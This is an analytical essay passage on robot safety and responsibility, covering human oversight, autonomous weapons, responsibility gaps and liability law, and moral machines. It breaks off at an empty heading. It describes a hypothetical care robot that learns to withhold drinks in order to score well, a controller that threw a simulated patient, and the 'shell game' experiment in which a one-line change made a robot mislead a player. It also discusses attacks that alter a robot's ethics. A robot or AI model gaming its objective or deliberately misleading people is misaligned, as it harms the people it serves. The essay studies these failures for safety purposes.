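Waymo disclosed its remote-assistance staffing in February 2026 after questions from Senator Ed Markey. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half were in the Philippines and the others in Arizona and Michigan. A specialist team based only in the United States handles collisions and contact with police. The company did not disclose how often its cars ask for help. The ratio may have changed since then,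 because Waymo has kept growing. It was operating in 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

One person cannot watch 43 cars continuously, so these assistants are not a safeguard when a pedestrian steps into the road. They can work well when few cars need them at once. If each car sent one request an hour and each request took a minute to answer, an assistant with 43 cars would be busy for 43 minutes of every hour. If all the requests arrived at the same moment, the last car would wait 43 minutes for an answer.

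In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe. The company later said that a surge in these requests had delayed the answers, leaving some cars stopped in the road. Waiting was safer than guessing for each car, but together the many waiting cars blocked traffic.

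The arrangement also gives the remote worker little authority, since the car's software can reject the advice. That is sensible for judgments about distance and speed, where the car's sensors provide more accurate and recent data. It would be harder to defend for a moral question. If a passenger was ill and a remote worker judged that the car should drop her at a hospital, the software should not be able to override that judgment to keep to the planned route.

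### Control without a hand on the controls

The Tempe operator had little control over what happened despite sitting within reach of the wheel, while a surgeon who programs a robot carefully and then stands back may have much more. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes an account of what real control consists of. It draws on an idea from the debate on free will, that people control an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons, whether or not they could have done otherwise. The paper applies this idea to a whole system of people and machines and sets two conditions for control.

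The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Uber's car failed this condition because its software was not designed to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, even though everyone involved had a strong reason not to hit pedestrians.

The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can always be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A company would not meet this condition by putting someone's name on a form if that person did not know how the machine worked.

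Neither condition for meaningful human control requires anyone to be steering the robot. Suppose a robot that lifts patients works at night without a nurse in the room. It stops if the patient refuses, because its designers and the hospital want it to respect refusals. The manager who put it on the ward knows its limits and accepts responsibility for using it there. The robot could then meet both conditions while the manager is asleep.

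In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio develop the tracking condition for cars that a person and a computer take turns driving, such as a Tesla on Autopilot. They compare it with a model from traffic psychology that separates planning a journey, choosing manoeuvres and moving the controls. A car might respond to its owner's general wish to get home without hurting anyone, but not to his momentary wish to overtake. On their approach, this need not reduce human control, because the more general reason may matter more.

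One objection to the tracking condition is that people's reasons conflict. A patient wants to be left alone, her doctor wants her to take her tablets, and the hospital needs her bed. A robot can respond to all three only if somebody has decided how to rank them, and the tracking condition does not provide a ranking. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity in existing accounts and tries to resolve it. The word "reasons" needs care, since it can mean either what actually motivates people or what ought to. A robot that carried out a cruel owner's wishes would respond to his reasons only in the first sense.

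The tracking condition is also a problem for people who see human control as an alternative to moral machines. A lift door can meet the condition with a simple sensor, but a general-purpose robot would have to respond to many different moral reasons, and it may need to be an explicit ethical agent to do so. In that case, meaningful human control would require some artificial moral agency, although a person would still have to answer for the result.

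### Weapons and the UN talks

The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 as part of the campaign to restrict autonomous weapons. A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself may do so hours after someone launches it, when different people are below. The International Committee of the Red Cross objects that such weapons, unlike bullets, can be unpredictable, and it wants people to retain control over the use of force. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a different safeguard, an "ethical governor", which is software in the weapon that would block unlawful attacks.

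Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 states have ratified. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument. The group may recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any one state can block them (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries favour a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed.

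The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the others. These rules would limit the situations in which oversight has to work, because a person can more easily control a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles over a small area of sea than one that searches a town for people.

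### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it in a safe state. Providers must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

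These duties cover most of the conditions for good oversight. But Uber's training for its operators suggests that warning people that they may become complacent does not keep them alert. A stop button is also of limited use when a robot is holding a patient.

Most robots will not come under Article 14 directly. Since an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), only certain provisions of the AI Act apply directly to AI in machines (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*). The European Commission must write the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. The same deadline applies to high-risk AI in products that remain under the Act's main product rules, which originally included medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A hospital's lifting robot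 could therefore come under either set of rules, depending on whether its maker sells it as a machine or as a medical device. The Act does not cover military robots.

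## Who is responsible when a robot that is not a moral agent does harm

When a careless nurse injures a patient, the patient can ask her why, blame her and claim compensation. If a robot that is not a moral agent causes the same injury, any blame must fall on the people who built, bought or supervised it. Some philosophers argue that once robots learn for themselves, none of those people will deserve the blame either, which leaves what they call a responsibility gap. This gap matters for safety as well as justice, because companies are more careful when they expect to be held responsible for injuries.

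### How learning machines might leave nobody to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The manual matters because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do, and so control it.

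A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of lifts in an office tower that adjust to the flow of passengers, for instance by waiting at the 34th floor during a week-long conference there. The lifts learn by trial and error, so some errors are normal. Suppose they leave an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child.

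In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. Its programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that it could attack the wrong people, and Sparrow thinks that blaming them for the choices of a machine that learns would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander accepted a risk by launching it, as he would by firing artillery that might miss, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame him once the weapon really chooses its own targets. Sparrow argues that the machine itself could be responsible only if people could punish it, which would require it to be able to suffer.

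Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could foresee the consequences.
2. When a machine learns in use, its makers and users can neither control nor foresee what it will do in a particular case.
3. So its makers and users are not responsible for the harm it does in such cases.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be a proper target of punishment.
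5. There are no other candidates, so nobody is responsible.

Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up learning machines, so morality and law must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks armies should do without autonomous weapons. He thinks respect for an enemy requires someone to be answerable for killing him, and that fighting a war without this accountability treats people like vermin.

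### A robot that learns to withhold drinks

Suppose a care home uses a robot at night to bring residents drinks and help them to the toilet. The robot keeps learning as it works, and its makers have set it to favour actions that let it answer calls quickly. After some weeks it learns that residents who drink less in the evening call less often at night, so it offers fewer drinks. One resident is hospitalised with dehydration. The robot never exceeded a force limit, and nobody told it to withhold water.

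The first premise is plausible, but it leaves open how precisely a person must foresee the harm. Nobody at the company predicted this routine, but engineers know that learning systems find unwanted ways of scoring well, as AIREC's controller did when it threw a simulated patient towards the wheelchair. A driver who speeds past a school can be responsible for hitting a child without knowing which one would run out. Similarly, the makers could be responsible for the dehydration if they knew that the robot might learn something harmful and did little to prevent it.

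Matthias considers a reply of this kind in a footnote and rejects it. A manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but he says this does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors, and so does not help decide who is responsible. He dismisses the figure too quickly, because the manufacturer would know from it how much risk it was imposing on passengers, and it can control whether to impose that risk. In another footnote, he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate point, but it is the main one in the case of the robot that withholds drinks.

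The second premise is only partly true in this case. The makers could not predict each of the robot's actions, but they chose what it would learn from. They could have fixed a minimum number of drinks, or stopped the robot from learning once it left the factory. The home's manager could have had staff record how much each resident drank. Any of these people who neglected an obvious precaution is at least partly to blame.

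The premise about the machine holds. The robot does not know that water matters to people, and switching it off would not punish it.

The conclusion is therefore false in the case as described, but a different version might support it. Suppose the makers tested for harmful routines and set a minimum number of drinks, and the staff checked the records every morning, but the robot still learned to offer drinks when residents were too sleepy to take them and recorded each drink as delivered. If nobody could reasonably have discovered this in time, nobody deserves blame.

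When a robot does harm although everyone involved took reasonable care, there may be no one to blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse in the same circumstances. They think people can accept this gap in blame as long as the technology lowers the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person low, and fails as rarely as engineers can manage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this assumes we already know what counts as reasonable care. Engineers broadly agree on that for bridges, but not yet for robots that learn. Until they do, a company can more easily claim that it did all anyone could expect.

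### Whether command is a kind of control

Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), disputes the premise about control. He argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm even with no human in the loop, and that people can be responsible because they are in command. The care home manager is in a similar position, because she decides whether the robot works on the ward that night, even though she does not choose how many drinks it offers. Her responsibility still depends on what she could have known, so this reply is strongest when the maker has told her about the risks.

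Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that robots such as driverless cars do act, but as junior partners in a collaboration with people. He concludes that people are responsible because they set the goals, supervise the robot and can change or stop it. This account fits most present robots well, but it does not settle how to divide the blame among the maker, the owner and the supervisor.

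Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, finds Sparrow's account of the weapon incoherent, because on that account the weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. In Robillard's view, the weapon either is a real agent, and should answer for what it does, or only carries out decisions that people have made. Sparrow infers that nobody else can be responsible for an autonomous agent's actions because the agent acts on its own ends. That reasoning does not apply to a robot that is autonomous only in the engineer's sense, because such a robot has no ends of its own.

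Sparrow would answer that child soldiers show this middle ground exists. They choose whom to shoot, and their commanders do not fully control them, but they understand too little to be responsible. But when a child soldier kills civilians, people usually blame the commander who armed the child rather than conclude that nobody is to blame. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of enlisting children and using them to fight, without having to show that he had controlled each shot. A company could likewise be to blame for releasing a robot it could not predict, even if it was not to blame for the robot's particular choice.

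### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. People can demand an explanation or a change in behaviour even when harsh blame would be out of place. Kiener (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because many people have contributed to the harm and each is responsible for it. The resident's family could still be no better off than with a gap, if each company they approach sends them on to another.

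These disagreements are partly about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that they repeat older disputes in the theory of responsibility. Cases where nobody is responsible for a harm are easy to find if being responsible means deserving to suffer for it, but rare if it means owing people an explanation and a remedy.

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur, but only when nobody was careless or malicious, and he sees little reason to worry about them. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, so one that is no cause for worry makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This argument relies too heavily on a definition. Nobody is to blame for the damage a hurricane does, and that does not make the damage worse.

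Champagne's argument about deterrence is better. Blame discourages people from causing harm, so harms for which nobody can be blamed may become more common. But in Königs's cases everyone has already taken proper care, and blaming them would not have made them take more. Champagne answers that nobody can foresee or limit what a truly autonomous robot will do, and that only a robot with something like free will creates a responsibility gap. He also says nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions. On that account, neither the care home's robot nor Matthias's lifts create a gap, although Champagne cites the lifts as a real example.

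Another solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) suggest something similar for hospitals that use AI whose workings nobody can follow. Doctors, developers and others would share responsibility for errors that are not strictly their fault.

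A volunteer gives the victims someone who will answer their questions, apologise and put things right. Her consent also removes some of the unfairness that worried Sparrow. But volunteering does not make her guilty, so there may still be no one to blame for the harm. The arrangement would also be worthless if a company could pick a junior employee to volunteer.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think much of this debate treats several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, each of which could arise in the care home.

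| What is missing | What it means | How it might arise in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone deserves blame for the harm | The makers and staff all have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People can explain their actions to one another | A nurse cannot tell the family why the robot offered so few drinks |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explain their decisions to citizens | A council that runs the home relies on software that its supplier keeps secret |
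| Active responsibility | People recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The engineers think only about how fast the robot answers calls |

Learning is only one cause of these gaps in blame. They already occur in large organisations when many people each contribute a little to a bad result, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. A self-driving car may depend on its manufacturer, a software supplier, data from other drivers, a standards agency and a licensing authority. Even if the car's software did not learn, it could be hard to find one person whose mistake caused a crash.

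The four gaps need different remedies. The makers could narrow the gap in moral accountability by having the robot keep a readable record of its actions and goals. The council could refuse to buy software it cannot inspect. Neither step would provide someone to blame, but either might help somebody notice the missing drinks before a resident fell ill.

The gap in active responsibility is the most important one for safety, because it exists before anyone is hurt. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, it can arise because engineers do not realise that preventing a certain harm is their job, or because they know this but lack the training to prevent it or the confidence to resist pressure from their managers. Giving the robot moral judgment would not correct either problem.

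*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) finds the traditional concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating the two is useful because a family that cannot find out who was at fault needs evidence, while a ward has to be reorganised if the wrong people control its robot.

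### Blame that lands in the wrong place

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that people who suffer a wrong often want somebody to be punished for it, and that robots will increasingly cause harm for which nobody deserves to be punished. He calls this mismatch a retribution gap. One danger is that people will punish a scapegoat.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure despite having had little control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots misjudged the confusing situation that followed. Many people see the Uber operator in the Tempe crash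 as another example, although she had also neglected her job.

In a moral crumple zone, too much blame falls on one person. This can occur together with a responsibility gap, although the two seem like opposites. If the home dismisses the night nurse for failing to notice the missing drinks, the family may feel that somebody has been held responsible for the harm. The company then has less reason to examine how the robot learned to withhold drinks.

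Experiments give some support to Elish's concern. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the person. The researchers warn that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers. However, the participants judged short written stories, while a real jury hears weeks of evidence.

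In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they attributed no mental states to these agents and did not expect punishment to deter anyone or satisfy the demand for retribution. Participants were also unwilling to let machines own assets, without which a machine could not pay a fine.

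Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He considers choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss, as when a nurse can treat only one of two dying patients. People who make these choices may be troubled by them for years, even if they chose as well as anyone could. Handing the choice to a machine would spare them this. That would help the nurse, but the machine would still need a rule for choosing. The hospital managers who adopted the rule would owe the dead patient's family an explanation, so the gap would be smaller than it first appears.

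### Making the robot answer for itself

If the gap in responsibility arises because no moral agent was controlling the robot, engineers might try to make the robot itself a moral agent. Whether this would close the gap depends on the kind of agent. An explicit ethical agent need not be conscious. A care robot of this kind might have weighed the residents' health and kept offering drinks, but if it had still chosen badly, it could not have felt guilt or suffered a penalty. It might have helped with moral accountability by citing the principle it applied. But its makers could also have used the excuse that the robot had decided for itself, which would have made the gap in culpability look wider.

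A full ethical agent, with consciousness and free will, could be responsible in the way a person is. Sparrow argues that this would be a strange solution, because to punish a machine, people would have to believe that it really suffered and that they would owe it something if they had punished it by mistake. The machine would then be a moral person, and sending it to war would be as serious as sending a human soldier. An army that built such robots to spare soldiers' lives would defeat its own purpose. Similarly, a care home that acquired one would have a worker with rights.

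Some lawmakers have considered making robots legal persons without assuming that they are moral ones. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make the robots responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The precedent is the corporation, which can own money and pay damages. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission did not adopt it. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

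Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main objection in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), which is that a company could use an electronic person to shield itself from liability. If the robot is liable for the resident's dehydration but owns nothing, the resident gets nothing, and the company that profited from the robot keeps its money. A government could require each robot to carry insurance or a compensation fund, but it could impose the same requirement on the robot's owner or maker, as many countries do with cars, so the robot's personhood would add nothing.

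### How a gap can make robots less safe

A simple calculation shows why this matters for safety. Suppose a company plans to sell 10,000 care robots and could add a check on how much residents drink for €200 per robot, or €2 million in all. Without the check, it expects five serious injuries, each causing €600,000 of harm, for a total of €3 million. Let *q* be the share of that harm that the company expects to pay for. On cost alone, it will add the check only if

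*€2 million < q × €3 million*

which means only if *q* is more than two thirds. If the company must pay for every injury, the check saves it €1 million. If half of the victims cannot prove their claims, the company expects to pay only €1.5 million without the check, so the check is no longer worth buying. If the law instead made each robot liable up to a fund of €100,000, the company would lose at most €500,000. In both cases five people suffer injuries that the company could have prevented, even though no safety standard has changed.

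The figures are invented, and companies also care about regulators, their reputations and often the residents themselves. But the example shows that safety depends on who pays for harm, and a court can make a company pay without finding it morally to blame. A responsibility gap therefore weakens this incentive only if it is also a gap in liability.

### How the law assigns the cost

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look like a bigger problem for the law than it is. Müller warns that people who work on ethics and policy tend to underestimate how many cases existing rules, such as those on product liability, can cover. Under negligence law, a victim usually has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, so a harm that nobody could have foreseen may go uncompensated. Under strict liability, the defendant pays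 even if it was careful. European product liability is strict, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024 to replace one from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. Two identical robots in the same care home could therefore come under different rules.

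The directive addresses Matthias's argument almost directly. It counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. Its preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. These rules would help the dehydrated resident, who could hardly reconstruct what the robot had learned.

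A manufacturer can still escape liability under the directive if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, including injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property. Fossa's patient, whose robot feeds her against her will without hurting her, would probably need to rely on other laws. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025, so a claim that the care home was negligent still depends on national law.

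In Britain, under a 2018 Act, the insurer of an automated car pays the victim of a crash that the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, but the victim does not have to wait for that dispute to end. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, though she must respond if the car signals her to take over. A company called the authorised self-driving entity will be responsible for how the car drives. Regulators will be able to fine it or withdraw its authorisation, and it will commit a crime if it gives them false safety information. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

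This arrangement is designed to avoid a moral crumple zone, since the person in the seat does not take the blame for the software. It also gives the company a duty before any crash, which addresses the gap in active responsibility. Neither Act requires the car to be an agent of any kind.

American juries have begun to divide the blame between drivers and manufacturers. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he reached down for his phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault and had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

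Autopilot requires a driver to supervise it, so the case does not show what a jury would do about a car with nobody at the wheel. But the jury did not put all the blame on the driver, and it did not need to decide whether the car was a moral agent. By awarding punitive damages, the jury also gave the victims' families some of the condemnation that Danaher thinks people want, and directed it at a company that could change its product.

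## Whether moral agency would make a robot safer

Whether moral agency would make a robot safer depends on what moral agency requires and how reliably a robot that had it would behave. Much of the case for moral robots rests on the assumption that a robot able to tell right from wrong would hurt fewer people. Most adults have this ability, but they still hurt one another often enough that societies need driving licences, machine guards and criminal courts.

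### What a moral agent might need

The least demanding account of moral agency comes from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who defend what they call "mindless morality" in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They define an agent as something that responds to its surroundings, can act without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it acts. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Whether something is an agent also depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features an observer takes into account. A learning robot is an agent to someone who only watches it and sees its rules change, but not to a programmer who can read the learning procedure and sees the robot follow the same rules throughout.

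The imaginary care robot that learned to offer residents fewer drinks meets all these conditions. It answered calls, acted unprompted, changed its own routine and put a resident in hospital. On this account it is a moral agent, but it is still dangerous, so agency of this kind does not make a robot safe. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises all three conditions and the idea of morality behind them.

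John Sullins sets slightly stricter conditions for moral agency. According to Sharkey, Sullins counts a robot as a moral agent if nobody controls it directly, its behaviour seems deliberate, and people can make sense of that behaviour only by assuming the robot has a responsibility to someone. A good care robot might already meet these conditions, but so might a bad one that residents had come to depend on.

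Other philosophers set conditions that probably no present robot meets. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, holds that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and apply moral rules correctly in clear cases. He argues that these abilities require consciousness. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment about zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. Véliz argues that algorithms, like zombies, cannot be responsible for inflicting pain because nobody can understand pain without having felt it, and that an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list with numbers attached.

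The thought experiment is a problem for anyone who wants robots to be conscious for the sake of safety. By definition, a zombie nurse would move exactly as a conscious nurse does, so it would drop just as many patients. Véliz could be right about responsibility even if consciousness made no difference to the number of injuries. In a real machine, feeling might help make it careful, as it seems to in people. But a robot that could suffer might also put its own survival ahead of a patient's.

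A further view is that a moral agent is anything that recognises moral reasons and acts on them, whether or not it is conscious. Its behaviour should change when a morally relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. For example, a lifting robot should stop if the patient says she is in pain, but not because of the colour of her gown. Present systems do this only in part. This account is the most closely connected with safety, because a robot that always perceived the morally relevant facts and responded to them correctly would avoid many injuries.

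### Whether machines would reason better than people

In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips suggested that a robot could live as a moral saint, which few people manage. The philosopher Eric Dietrich later argued that people are genetically disposed to behave immorally and should leave the planet to better machines. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons partly agree with him. They think evolution has inclined people to favour themselves and their own group, and that engineers can build machines without this bias. Such machines might serve as role models.

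Ronald Arkin does not expect a military robot to be perfectly ethical, but he is convinced that robots can behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do. Sharkey lists Arkin's reasons. A robot need not protect itself, has no fear or anger to cloud its judgment, and will not force what it sees to fit what it expected. It may also have better sensors, combine information faster, and report any crimes it observes.

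Hardly any of these advantages depend on moral reasoning. Better sensors would also help a weapon that applied fixed rules, and a designer can leave out self-preservation without adding any ethics. The claim about expectations is also doubtful for machines that learn, since they may misread a scene that differs from their training examples. Arkin's reasons mainly support the view that some robots could behave better than frightened soldiers, which might be true even if the robots were not moral agents.

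Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that nobody can call a machine a better moral reasoner without a standard of moral truth to judge it by, and philosophers do not agree on one. If a machine produced a moral truth that no human had discovered, people would have to take it on faith. Rosas replies, in Poulsen and colleagues, that this scepticism is misplaced because most people already accept human rights and democratic law, and a machine could start from those. Neely adds that nobody requires people to have a finished moral theory before they act. She expects a machine to be better than people mainly at keeping track of every factor.

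The objection is strong against the claim that machines would settle disputed questions better than people, but weaker against the claim that they would follow agreed standards more consistently. Agreed standards cover most injuries, and nobody needs a theory of moral truth to know that a nurse should not drop a patient out of anger. But consistency also spreads mistakes. A mistaken view about pain relief in a robot's software would affect every home that used it, whereas a nurse with the same view would harm only her own patients.

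### A robot that guards a hole

Winfield's hole-guarding robot is one of the few moral machines that researchers have tested physically. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two research efforts that had put even limited moral principles into real robots, their own and the Andersons'.

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. Robot A had to reach a goal without entering a virtual hole 60 centimetres across. Robot H stood in for a person who could not see the hole and was heading straight for it.

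Twice a second, A's software took the positions and headings of both robots from overhead cameras. It then simulated about 30 possible next moves for A to predict where each would leave A and H ten seconds later. The simulator ran on a nearby laptop at about 600 times real speed, so half a second was just enough for 30 ten-second simulations. The software scored the danger to each robot and picked a move. The paper explains the scoring with a simpler case in which the robot has four options and a score of 10 means a probable fall into the hole.

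| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the person, which here means moving right and bumping into her.

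When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was present, A left its route, headed H off and then went on to its goal. This worked in every run, although Winfield and colleagues do not say how many there were. The researchers then added a second stand-in for a person, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014), a blog post about the same experiments, reports the results of 33 runs. A rescued one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

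A had time to save at least one of H and H2 in those 14 runs, but it kept switching between them and reached neither. It chose again every half second, and nothing in its program favoured finishing a rescue it had begun. Because H and H2 were in almost equal danger, a slight change in their positions could reverse the choice. A did better when chance differences in timing made one robot's danger appear first. It then sometimes had time to reach the second robot after dealing with the first.

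The researchers had deliberately left out a rule for choosing, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. A rule to finish the first rescue before considering another would probably have prevented most of the dithering, and it requires no moral insight. In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield later cited these experiments as evidence that robots do not resolve dilemmas better than people. The experiments are poor evidence for such a general claim, since this robot was designed without a tie-breaker. They show that a machine can give everyone's safety equal weight and still save fewer people than one with an arbitrary rule.

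The setting also made the task much easier, because A's software already contained the hole's position and the cameras supplied every robot's location. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* rightly makes only a modest claim for the robot, that it can attend to consequences, which are one kind of moral consideration, but can't choose the right action all things considered.

### The shell game

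A robot that can predict what will hurt a person can also use that prediction to hurt her. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They based the experiment on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for the player and walked towards one of two spots on the floor, and only the other robot, the player's assistant, knew which spot was correct.

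The assistant had five options. It could do nothing, walk to either spot, or point to either spot. About once a second, it worked out from the player's direction which spot she was approaching and predicted where each option would leave them both. It assumed that she would go wherever it pointed. It then scored each predicted position with the formula

*q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))*

where *d* is the distance in metres from the wrong spot. Standing on the wrong spot scores about 0.08, and standing half a metre away scores about 0.92. If the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2, the assistant took the best one.

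The ethical version of the program used the player's score. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that determined whose score counted and whether a higher or lower score was better.

| Version | What it maximised | Player approaching the correct spot | Player approaching the wrong spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's score | Did nothing | Pointed to the correct spot, and she changed course |
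| Competitive | Its own score | Went there itself and blocked her | Went to the correct spot and let her lose |
| Aggressive | The player's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong spot, and she changed course | Did nothing |

The aggressive robot gained nothing by misleading the player. A force limit would not have stopped it either, because it only had to raise an arm.

Vanderelst and Winfield warn that a dishonest manufacturer could adjust a robot's ethics to exploit its customers, a user could choose bad settings, or a hacker could alter a whole fleet of cars. Any robot can be hacked, but they argue that explicit ethical rules are a uniquely attractive target because a few lines of code govern so much of the robot's behaviour. Encryption would help, as would making the robot check its rules against a secure server and switch its ethics off if the check failed. They doubt that either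 measure would stop a determined attacker, and they seriously question whether anyone should put ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots.

Their argument is strongest for a simple robot that, without moral rules, would have no information about what people want. An attacker who took over an ordinary lawnmower would have to supply that information. A general-purpose robot already has much of it, because its models could not be useful without having learned how people behave, so removing its moral rules would leave most of the dangerous ability in place. For such a robot, the experiment better supports keeping separate physical limits that the same attacker could not change.

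### The ethical governor

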